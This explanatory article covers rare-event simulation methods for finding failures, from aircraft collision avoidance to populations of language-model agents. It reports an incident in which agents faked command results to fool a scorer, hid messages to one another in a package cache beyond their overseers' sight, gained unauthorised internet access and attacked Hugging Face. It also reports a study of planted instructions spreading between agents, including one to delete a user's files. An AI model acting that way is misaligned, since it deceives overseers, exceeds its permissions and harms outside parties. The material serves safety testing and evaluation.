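# Adaptive stress testing and rare-event search for failures in simulation

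## What it means to search a simulator for rare failures

Adaptive stress testing and rare-event search steer simulation runs towards failures that ordinary runs almost never produce. Engineers developed these methods for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving, where a fault that occurs once in a million encounters can still kill people and real-world testing is slow or dangerous. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. Populations of AI agents that pass messages to one another are a harder case, because nobody can list in advance all the ways such a population might fail.

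A simulator is a program that computes, step by step, how a system and its surroundings change. The *system under test* is the part whose failures the engineer wants to find. It may be one controller, such as the collision avoidance software on an aircraft, or a population of agents and the rules that connect them. A *disturbance* is anything the search may vary in a run, such as sensor noise, another pilot's turn, a false message, or an agent's error. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution of disturbances in real operation. Each run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and disturbances from start to finish.

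The last component is the *failure event*, the exact condition that makes a run count as a failure. In an aviation example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Software testers use the same device, which *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) calls an "oracle", a function that returns 1 if an input reveals a failure and 0 if it does not.

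Most of these methods treat the system under test as a black box. The engineer feeds in disturbances and observes the trajectory, without using any knowledge of the system's internals. Formal verification instead reasons about a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists. But it has to account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues note that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. Black-box methods are therefore the remaining option for language-model agents.

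### Three questions

The question "Does this system have rare failures?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different methods. Let x be the sequence of disturbances in one run and p(x) its probability under the disturbance model.

*Can it fail?* In falsification, the task is to find any x that leads to the failure event. One example is enough, regardless of p(x).

Finding the most likely failure means finding the sequence with the highest p(x) among all those that lead to failure. Engineers can expect this failure first, and it is often the one to fix first.

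*How often does it fail?* The answer is the total probability of all the sequences that lead to failure. Regulators and insurers tend to want this answer, and it usually takes the most computation to get.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SCARCE* about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Automated attack programs are good at showing that a model can be jailbroken, but they are built to generate attacks, so a developer cannot use their success rates to judge how likely a jailbreak is among real users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in searches for extreme failures, which reveal where and how a model fails but not how probable those failures are.

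### The relay example

A small invented example, simple enough to work out by hand, shows the differences. A network of 200 language-model agents runs for 20 rounds. Each agent makes one model call per round, so one run takes 4,000 calls. A false delivery notice circulates, and each agent independently accepts it with probability 0.01. Three of the agents are relays, which decide whether to accept the notice in rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively. More than half of the agents act on the notice if and only if all three relays accept it, no matter how many of the other 197 agents do.

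The failure event is that more than half of the agents act on the false notice. The disturbances are the 200 decisions to accept or reject it.

An engineer who only wants to know whether the network can fail could ignore the 0.01 probability of a wrong acceptance and decide for each agent by coin toss. The network fails if three particular tosses go wrong, so one run in eight will fail and the search takes only minutes. But a failing run found this way contains about a hundred wrong acceptances, so its probability under the disturbance model is around 10⁻²⁰⁰. It proves that the network can fail, but such a run will almost certainly never occur in practice.

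In the most likely failure, by contrast, the three relays accept and the other 197 agents reject. Its probability is 0.01³ × 0.99¹⁹⁷, or about 1.4 in ten million. The total failure probability is 0.01³, or one in a million, so even the most likely failing trajectory accounts for only about a seventh of it. The rest comes from runs in which one or more of the other agents also accept, which doesn't affect whether the run fails.

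The example assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption because agents that run on the same underlying model would tend to make the same mistakes. It also assumes that the engineer knows which agents are the relays. In a real network, a search would have to discover that those three agents matter and the other 197 do not.

### Why direct sampling breaks down

The obvious way to find out how often a system fails is direct sampling, also known as plain Monte Carlo: draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the simulator N times, and divide the number of failures by N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive its error in a few lines. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so with failure probability p the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). The average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square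 root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN) when p is small.

Estimating p with a relative error of ε requires N = 1/(pε²) runs. In the relay example, where p is one in a million, an error of 10% requires 100 million runs, or 400 billion model calls. Since pN is the expected number of failures, estimating a failure rate to within 10% requires seeing about a hundred failures, and halving the error requires four times as many.

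The time required is as discouraging as the cost. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, assumes an average of five seconds to generate and run one test. At that pace, running 100 million tests one after another would take almost 16 years, and a single relay run contains 4,000 calls. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of calls.

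With fewer runs, the estimated failure rate is usually zero. An engineer who runs the relay network 100,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and after a million runs the chance is still 37%. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) shows the same effect in estimates of the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −4.5, which is about 3.4 in a million. The estimates stayed at exactly zero for samples of up to 100,000. They were still poor at a million and at ten million; for ten million, the formula predicts a relative error of about 17%. Seeing no failures does put an upper limit on p, but a loose one. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how most of an ordinary test campaign can go on runs in which nothing happens, so that the engineer learns little about the failure rate.

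Direct sampling has a major advantage for populations of agents because its accuracy, as Beck and Zuev point out, does not depend on how many random quantities a run contains or on how irregular the set of failing runs is. It can therefore be applied unchanged to 200 agents instead of two aircraft, and only the computation per run increases. Steered methods need far fewer runs when they work, but they rely on some indication of where failures lie or how close a run has come to one. The distance between two aircraft is an obvious candidate, but finding such an indication for a network of agents is a large part of the problem.

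### From aircraft encounters to networks of agents

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates the two main families of techniques, importance sampling and splitting, to the 1950s. Importance sampling draws disturbances from an altered distribution under which failures are common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Splitting copies the runs that have come closest to failure and continues from there. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) credits splitting to Kahn and Harris and to Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, who studied the transmission of particles and the shapes of polymer molecules. Reliability engineers later developed a close relative, subset simulation, to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. It has since spread to fire risk, aerospace and nuclear engineering.

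The US Federal Aviation Administration requires rigorous safety studies before it allows a collision avoidance system into the airspace. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) explains that flight tests cannot meet this requirement because they cover only a few situations. Kuchar (2005), in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes a certification process centred on a statistically valid estimate of performance. The quality of that estimate is limited by the quality of the disturbance model. In this field the disturbance model is the encounter model, which generates random but realistic encounters between aircraft, and Kochenderfer (2009) reports encounter models that use hundreds of times more data than their predecessors. Adaptive stress testing grew out of the same line of work. *Adaptive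 Stress Testing* (2018) uses it to search for the most likely near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system then in service.

Control engineers concentrated on whether a system can fail at all. They wrote safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and computed how far each simulation run was from breaking them. An optimiser could then reduce that distance. Corso and colleagues cite falsification software of this kind from 2010 and 2011.

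Research on automated driving returned to the question of how often failures occur. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, cite an estimate that demonstrating safety on real roads would take hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions. They instead built a simulator, learned a model of ordinary drivers from US highway data, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a dangerous event, which was 2 to 20 times faster than direct sampling. This is a useful gain, but even with a 20-fold speedup, the relay example would still need five million runs.

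Work on language models began in earnest in 2025. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a limited set of test queries to forecast which bad behaviours would emerge across up to a thousand times as many queries. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied the probability of rare complete responses. They found that the field was at an early stage and that direct sampling was the only method comparable to their own. They used a small model that writes children's stories, partly because they could generate millions of samples from it.

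Several more methods followed within months. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which it describes as too small to estimate by direct sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts computation during generation towards partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. The methods differ in what they treat as random. Some vary the prompt, while others, such as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to the event. The resulting probabilities measure different things and are not directly comparable.

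All of these studies test a single model, and fewer studies cover populations of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing", because an agent's decisions depend on the messages it has already received, and a test with isolated prompts cannot reproduce that history. It also warns that repeated runs under normal conditions are a poor way to explore rare failures, and recommends interventions such as a communication breakdown or a malfunctioning agent. These interventions are a good way to learn whether a population can fail, but when an engineer imposes them by hand, the test does not show how often such disturbances would occur. Estimating that frequency requires a disturbance model and the methods that use it.

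### Which method answers which question

The survey by Corso and colleagues groups the algorithms into four families. Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) search for failing runs, including the most likely one. Importance sampling, the fourth, estimates probabilities, and the survey includes multilevel splitting in this family. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), whose lead author, Mykel Kochenderfer, also co-wrote the survey, covers the same ground at greater length. According to Penguin Random House, it begins with how to formulate a problem, then covers falsification, failure probability, formal methods and how to monitor systems in operation. A free PDF is available (JuliaCon, 2025).

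Neither map deals mainly with agent populations, so the table below adds two approaches that suit them. Trigger-set search looks for a small set of initial faults that starts a cascade, which is a failure that spreads from agent to agent. In the relay example, those faults are the three relays' wrong acceptances. In scenario writing, a language model proposes situations that might cause trouble. The table has no row for surrogate models, which approximate the simulator and take less computation to run, because they can speed up the search for an answer to any of the three questions.

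| Question | What the search returns | Main methods | Answer in the relay example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fail? | Any failing trajectory, however improbable | Falsification; trigger-set search; scenario writing by language models | Yes: any run in which all three relays accept |
| What is the most likely failure? | The failing trajectory with the highest probability | Adaptive stress testing; optimisation that also scores likelihood | The three relays accept and the other 197 agents reject (about 1.4 in ten million) |
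| How often does it fail? | A probability with an error estimate | Direct sampling; importance sampling; multilevel splitting | One run in a million |

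## Turning a systemic failure into something a search can score

Before a search can start, the engineer has to define the failure event and usually a *progress score*, a number that shows how close a run came to failing. Direct sampling needs only the failure event, but steered methods also need the score to choose which runs to build on, because almost all of their early runs end safely. Falsification tools minimise the score, multilevel splitting divides it into stages, and adaptive stress testing penalises runs that end without a failure.

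### Two aircraft

Near mid-air collisions are the clear case. Corso and colleagues write the rule against them in signal temporal logic, the version of temporal logic for numerical quantities:

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet, □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

One progress score is the miss distance, the separation at closest approach. Another is robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a rule written as a temporal logic formula. Each comparison in the formula gives a margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

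At any moment the aircraft are safe if they are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. The margin is therefore the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The robustness of the run is the lowest margin it reaches. Aircraft that are 600 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet vertically have a margin of 100. If the horizontal separation shrinks to 450 feet, the margin drops to −20 and the run has failed.

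This score still treats a foot of horizontal separation like a foot of vertical separation, although the two thresholds differ by a factor of five. Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the largest values can dominate robustness. Engineers can rescale the variables, but only if they know the range of each one. Robustness also has kinks where the minimum or maximum switches from one variable to another, which makes it harder to optimise.

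### From aircraft to agents

The same arithmetic works for the relay example, with the rule "the share of agents acting on the notice stays below 0.5 for 20 rounds". The robustness of a run is 0.5 minus the highest share reached, so a peak of 0.31 gives 0.19 and a peak of 0.62 gives −0.12. A run that peaks at exactly 0.5 scores zero, and the engineer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a failure. Here it does not, because the failure event requires more than half.

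*Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (Xu and Julius, 2016) introduces a version of the language for rules of this kind. An inner formula describes what one agent does, and an outer formula sets limits on how many agents do it. One example requires at least three police officers in a lobby between 10am and 2pm, each present for at least 20 minutes in every hour. The method treats the agents in a group as interchangeable. That suits the failure event in the relay example, which depends only on a count, but it doesn't help explain how the failure comes about, because three of the agents matter far more than the rest.

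*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a library that computes robustness and has a Python interface. Some rules need a richer language than ordinary temporal logic. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, this logic can require an alarm to go off within a set number of steps but cannot limit the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic for rates.

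*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) raises the broader objection that standard temporal logics assume a system either satisfies a property or does not, while the safety of a language-model agent is probabilistic. This is less of a problem in simulation, where the formula only has to score one run at a time and the probability comes from many runs.

### Choosing events and thresholds

Populations of agents can fail in many ways. Each event below requires a different measurement and contains at least one number or boundary that the engineer must choose.

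| Failure event | What to measure | What is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade size | The highest share of agents that act on an error | The share that counts as systemic, and which agents to include in the total |
| Lost welfare | Each party's outcome compared with a baseline | The baseline, and how to weigh one party's loss against another's gain |
| Collusion | Coordination beyond what the same agents show when they cannot communicate | How much extra coordination counts |
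| Resource exhaustion | Load on a shared service as a fraction of its capacity | How long an overload must last |
| Failure to recover | Time until the system returns to its normal range | The deadline, and the width of the normal range |
| Harm that no single agent's log shows | Linked records of what each agent read, wrote and passed on | How far apart two steps can be and still count as connected |

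A market simulation shows how much these choices matter. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade a stock, then simulated an hour of trading by up to 800 agents that trade the same way. They define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the stock's true value and a severe one as a fall of at least 10%, using the 2010 crash of about 9% as a reference. In one test, a large seller with no hostile intent pushed the price down. With 400 agents in the market, the average deepest fall was 6.7% if they traded like DeepSeek's model and 4.6% if they traded like Google's Gemini. Judged by these averages, only the DeepSeek market fails at a threshold of 5%, but both fail at 4% and neither fails at 10%. Reporting the depth of the fall as well as the number of crashes is therefore useful.

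The choice of what to measure matters as much as the threshold. In a run with 400 agents and a fake headline, the price fell from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes, so the closing price didn't show the harm to investors. In such runs the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below value, and with 400 agents the investors lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares.

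A threshold can also fail because its reference point moves. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the previous five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market, and it never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

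Collusion is harder to define, because similar behaviour is poor evidence of it. The agents in this market sold together without exchanging messages. They saw the same headline and, in most tests, ran on the same model. Defining the event as "many agents make the same trade within four minutes" would have wrongly classed them as colluding, so the measurement needs a comparison with agents that cannot communicate.

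The difficulty with recovery is logical. Corso and colleagues explain that one run can disprove the claim that something bad never happens, but not the claim that something good will eventually happen, because the good event could still come after the run ends. "The network recovers" therefore needs a deadline, such as "within 20 rounds", and a network that needs 21 rounds then fails.

Harm spread across several logs is the hardest to measure. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which deals with agents in defence staff work, argues that such violations arise from a combination of steps, so safeguards that check each event separately miss them. To check rules about where data may be kept, the monitor also has to track what each folder contains, because an agent may move a folder and its files to another system during the run.

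### A score that barely moves

A correct failure event can still produce a useless progress score. Suppose that in a typical relay run, until all three relays have accepted the false notice, only the agents that accept it act on it. About two of the 200 agents accept it by mistake, so the share acting is about 1%. The first two relays to accept each raise that share by half a percentage point, which lowers robustness only from 0.49 to 0.48. When the third relay accepts, robustness drops below zero.

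Chance variation hides even these small steps. The number of other agents that accept has a standard deviation of 1.4 across runs, more than the one agent that each relay adds. A search guided by the share may also pursue the wrong changes. Getting 40 ordinary agents to accept raises the share to about 20% but brings the network no closer to failure.

The number of relays that have accepted is a much better score. At least one relay accepts in about 3% of runs, so the search starts to make progress after a few dozen runs. Of the runs where at least one accepts, about 1% have two or more accepting, and of these about 0.3% have all three. This score splits a one-in-a-million event into three steps that are each much more likely.

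It is hard to know in advance what a score should count. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, call finding a good score (their "importance function") a "highly non-trivial task". Their example is a coin with a 1-in-80 chance of landing heads, where the rare event is at least three heads in eight flips. The number of heads so far is a reasonable score, but it ignores how many flips remain. After two heads, the chance of getting a third is about 7% with six flips left but 1.25% with one left.

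Budde and colleagues derive the score automatically from a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into failure of the whole. They score each node and combine the scores up to the top of the tree. In the relay example, the tree would have three relays under a single "and", and counting the failed relays would give the right score. But drawing that tree requires knowing which agents are the relays. For a real network, the engineer may know only who can send messages to whom, which suggests which agents might be relays but doesn't show how the agents respond.

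Another option is to learn the score from runs with an exaggerated error rate. If each agent accepts or rejects by coin toss, one relay run in eight fails, so 80 runs produce about ten failures. The three relays accept in all ten. An ordinary agent has a one in 1,024 chance of doing the same, so we would expect fewer than one of the other 197 to look like a relay by chance. This takes 320,000 model calls, compared with the 400 billion that direct sampling needs for a 10% error. It works because the invented network fails in the same way at both error rates, but a real network in which half the agents are wrong may fail for reasons that never arise when 1% are.

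### Badly written scores and unreliable judges

A search finds whatever satisfies the written definition of failure, including cases the engineer never meant to include. In slides on testing automated vehicles, the Toyota Research Institute of North America gives the example of the requirement "never crash". If the search controls another car, it can violate this requirement by driving that car into the vehicle under test. The requirement needs an "unless" clause that excludes crashes the vehicle could not have avoided. An engineer testing a network of agents faces the same problem if the search can forge instructions from the network's owner, because it will find that agents obey their owner, which is not a fault.

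The system under test can also interfere with the score. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how this grew out of attempts to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command results. The fakes that METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but they show why the definition of a failure event should rely on records that the simulator keeps outside the agents' reach.

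Many events, such as deception, have no simple measurement, so engineers ask a language model to judge each run. METR had to do this because of the volume of material, and used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls. Its AI analysts missed some of the faked results and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analyst did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The wording of the question also mattered. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other tampering with the scorer. Similarly, when Wang and Saxena asked a language model to rate 15 published trading systems, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the judgments.

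When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the estimated failure rate more than its misses do. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe relay run in a thousand. In a million runs, it will flag about a thousand safe runs and perhaps one real failure, so the estimated rate will be about a thousand times too high. If it misses one real failure in five, the estimate will be 20% too low. Steering makes false alarms more common, because a search that optimises the judge's verdict will also find safe runs that the judge wrongly flags. People can check the flagged runs, but that won't find the failures the judge missed.

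### The event nobody defined

The Hugging Face attack is a test of whether anyone could have chosen the right event beforehand. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls reading that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assuming this was a garbled account of something ordinary. The table below applies several possible definitions of that event to the timeline in METR's report and to the one in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which Willison (2026) compiled from a talk by OpenAI. Times are in UTC, and some are approximate.

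| Event definition | When it would first have been met |
|---|---|
| More than half of all agents join in | Never |
| An agent runs code on Hugging Face's servers | July 11, 16:00 |
| An agent runs code on an outsider's machine without permission | July 9, morning |
| A shared service breaks down | July 4 |
| An agent gains internet access that it was not given | May 26 |
| An agent reads a note that another agent left for it | May, during training; July 8, by 17:00, in the runs that led to the attack |

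The cascade rule from the relay example would have missed the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined were at most about 4% of the total. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined. The attack was either a small incident or an almost complete cascade, depending on which agents the engineer counts.

On July 4, agents overloaded Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software packages, and the breakdown led OpenAI to open a security investigation. OpenAI erased the agents' messages and fixed the weakness they had used to gain control of the service. New runs began on July 7, and within a day agents had found another way to leave messages on Artifactory. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face until July 20.

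The definition about notes is the best of these. In the July runs, it would have given almost 60 hours' warning before agents first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers, early on July 11. It also didn't require anyone to foresee hacking, because OpenAI already intended the agents to be isolated. An engineer can turn any such design assumption into a failure event by writing down what would violate it.

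The agents wrote their messages as directory names in Artifactory's cache, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A metric that flagged any shared data would have raised constant false alarms, because a cache exists so that one user's download can serve the next. A workable metric would look for entries that one agent invented and another then read. That metric is useless for a population like the relay network, whose agents are supposed to exchange messages. There the engineer has to specify in advance which messages are harmful, which is much harder.

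The simulator also has to make the failure possible. Agents usually began looking for ways to cheat because their task was impossible, as it was for an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets. They found one another through Artifactory, a service they all shared. If the simulator had contained only solvable tasks, or had given each agent a separate copy of Artifactory, a search would probably have found nothing, however well the engineer had defined the event.

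## Modelling disturbances and how likely they are

A search that can drive another car into the vehicle under test, or decide every relay agent's answer by coin toss, will find failures in almost any system. Testers use a disturbance model to judge which of these failures are likely enough to be worth fixing, and adaptive stress testing includes that likelihood in its reward.

An error in the disturbance model can lead to a bad design decision. In some of the near mid-air collisions that adaptive stress testing found in simulations of ACAS X, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude as they were about to pass. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes these cases as even rarer than the model predicts, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. Designers who trusted the model could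 have tuned ACAS X to intervene sooner, which would have caused more alerts in ordinary flights.

### Learning from radar

Aviation is a favourable case for modelling disturbances because engineers could observe real traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from nine months of data from more than 120 US radars. The data cover about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with an individual transponder code, which usually means a controller is handling them. According to *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, the laboratory drew on 427,367 encounters, compared with 1,683 and 2,387 for two earlier models. Recorded near collisions are still too rare to simply replay, so the model has to generalise from ordinary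 close encounters.

The aircraft encounter model uses two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The first network samples the starting situation, including the altitude layer, the speeds and the angle of approach. The second samples each aircraft's next vertical rate and turn rate from the current values at each time step. A full table of transitions between all possible states would need hundreds of millions of probabilities, too many to estimate from the radar data. Keeping only the direct dependencies reduces that to thousands.

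The dependencies make the encounters realistic. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so sampling altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic flights. The paths of two aircraft are also related if a controller has already intervened, so the model samples them jointly. For aircraft that fly by sight with no controller involved, developers sample each path independently and then combine them.

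Even this model covers only two aircraft for about a minute, and almost all of the recorded aircraft had pilots on board. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying it to unmanned aircraft without adjustment, since these may turn and climb differently. Newer models use crowdsourced position broadcasts, which, as *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) explains, let developers build a separate model for each type of aircraft. For new types with too little data, they rely on expert knowledge. For encounters between three aircraft, which the original model doesn't cover, *Adaptive Stress Testing* placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre, and drew their speeds and altitudes uniformly from preset ranges.

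### A density is not a probability

*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of its two-aircraft collisions and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for one with three aircraft. Both numbers are probability densities, which the paper describes as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood", so their ratio of about 100 billion does not mean that the three-aircraft collision is that many times more likely.

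A quantity that varies continuously, such as vertical speed, has zero probability of taking any exact value. Its density is the probability per unit, which must be multiplied by the width of a range to give a probability. The density therefore depends on the unit, and switching from feet per second to feet per minute divides the density of each vertical speed by 60. Over a run with 40 such disturbances, this makes the run look about 10⁷¹ times less likely, although the aircraft behave identically.

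A run's density also depends on its length, so longer runs can look more or less likely for reasons unrelated to plausibility. Sensor noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. A run with ten readings at that peak has a density of about a million, and one with 20 has about a trillion. If the standard deviation is 10, the peak is about 0.04 and ten readings give about 10⁻¹⁴. A comparison makes sense only between runs that have the same number of disturbances, in the same units and from the same model. Searches that stop at the first failure return runs of different lengths, so it is safer to compare each failing run with ordinary simulated runs of the same length.

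Decisions such as accepting or rejecting a notice do have true probabilities, but the probability of a whole run still shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the relay network, the most probable single outcome is that nobody accepts, which happens in 13% of runs when there is no shared fault. With 2,000 agents, the same uneventful outcome would have a probability of two in a billion.

### What could stand in for radar data

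Engineers have much less evidence about how likely disturbances are in agent populations. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call calibration to real deployments the central open problem in their models of agent fleets. There are at least five possible substitutes for such calibration.

| Source of plausibility | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
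| Logged traffic | Real messages, in their real order and combinations | Events that have not happened yet; the effect of a new model or tool |
| Measured error rates | How often one agent gets a given task wrong | Whether agents go wrong together |
| Token probabilities | How likely a model is to write a given reply to a given input | How likely that input is, and whether the reply does harm |
| Expert ranges | Disturbances for which there are no data | How likely each value in the range is |
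| A budget on disturbed agents | The worst that a given number of faulty agents can do | How often that many agents are faulty |

Logged traffic is the closest to radar data. Logs from one generation of agents may describe the next generation poorly, just as an encounter model may describe unmanned aircraft poorly.

Error rates are easy to measure. If all 200 relay agents have the same 1% error rate, about 50 runs are enough to estimate it to within 10%. But the estimate applies only to the conditions tested. Nagaraj and Lee note that harmful actions are rare and that attackers work to make past rates useless. For deliberate attacks, they propose ranking disturbances by the resources an attacker would need to cause them, instead of by how rare they are.

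A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole message. Using these probabilities as a disturbance model has two problems. Long messages get tiny probabilities even when they are ordinary. The same false claim can also be worded in thousands of ways, and the engineer needs the combined probability of all of them.

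A search can use a budget, which limits the number of faults, without assigning them probabilities. Power grid operators already work with a budget of one, since they must run the grid so that no single outage can start a cascade. In the relay network, two wrong acceptances cannot cause a failure. With a budget of three, exactly one of the 1,313,400 possible trios of agents causes one. An engineer then knows that a failure takes three faults, but still has to find out how often three faults coincide.

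These substitutes can be combined. It seems sensible to use measured rates for ordinary mistakes and a budget for attacks, as long as the engineer reports the two results separately.

### When the disturbance is a message

Between agents, the most important disturbance is often the content of a message. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that get an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers planted the idea in one agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, and that agent could only message the others. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. The researchers planted the idea in one of these files, SOUL.md, which feeds into the agent's system prompt. They found effective wordings by having a language model rewrite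 candidates over several generations and keeping the ones that spread best.

Harmless ideas, such as a deep love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans took hold in teams running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not in teams running GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In the paired experiment, however, Haiku agents passed on instructions to delete a user's files when the message presented this as routine tidying, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to messages that asked for an action. A single "gullibility rate" for each model would therefore be a poor disturbance model.

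How often agents spread the message also depended on their situation. Agents with the instructions in SOUL.md passed them on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved them in another file. Agents with a task to do often focused on it and didn't spread the message. A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave almost complete protection, even against new messages that the researchers evolved to overcome it. If deployed agents have such a warning in their system prompt, a simulation that leaves it out could badly overestimate how often messages spread.

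In a simulated social network, the same method failed to produce messages that spread. Only a hybrid, which used an install script to overwrite SOUL.md, had moderate success. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

To use such results, an engineer needs to know both how often a message of this kind arrives and how likely agents are to accept it and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* measures only the second, and for messages selected because they spread. After a message arrives, the 55% rate is enough for the idea to grow if each infected agent meets two or more others, while at 17% each must meet about six.

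The message also changes as agents pass it on. After several exchanges, a call for AI rights had become a vaguer promise among agents to treat one another as real. The simulator therefore has to let agents reword messages. Invented messages also have to resemble real ones, which is a separate problem.

### Agents that fail together

The hardest part of a disturbance model for agents is how their errors depend on each other. Suppose the three relays in the relay example run on the same model, and a faulty update makes all three accept the notice with probability 0.001. Each agent's own error rate stays at 0.01. The failure probability is now

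0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

Testing agents individually would hardly reveal the change. Each relay now accepts in 1.1% of runs instead of 1%, and it would take about 40,000 runs to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. If the relays' own error rate were slightly lower, so that the total stayed at 1%, testing them one at a time could never reveal the change. The correlation between any two relays would be only about 0.1, which may seem harmless. Measuring how often all three fail together, to within 10%, takes about 100,000 runs. A search that can vary only the agents' separate decisions will never find the faulty update, because the update is not among its disturbances.

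Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of dependence on a larger scale in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, using simulations of the Polish grid and a synthetic grid for the western United States. They modelled the dependence with a copula. Each line had a hidden, normally distributed variable and counted as out if the variable fell below a threshold, which fixed that line's own outage rate. Correlating the hidden variables made nearby lines more likely to fail together without making any single line less reliable.

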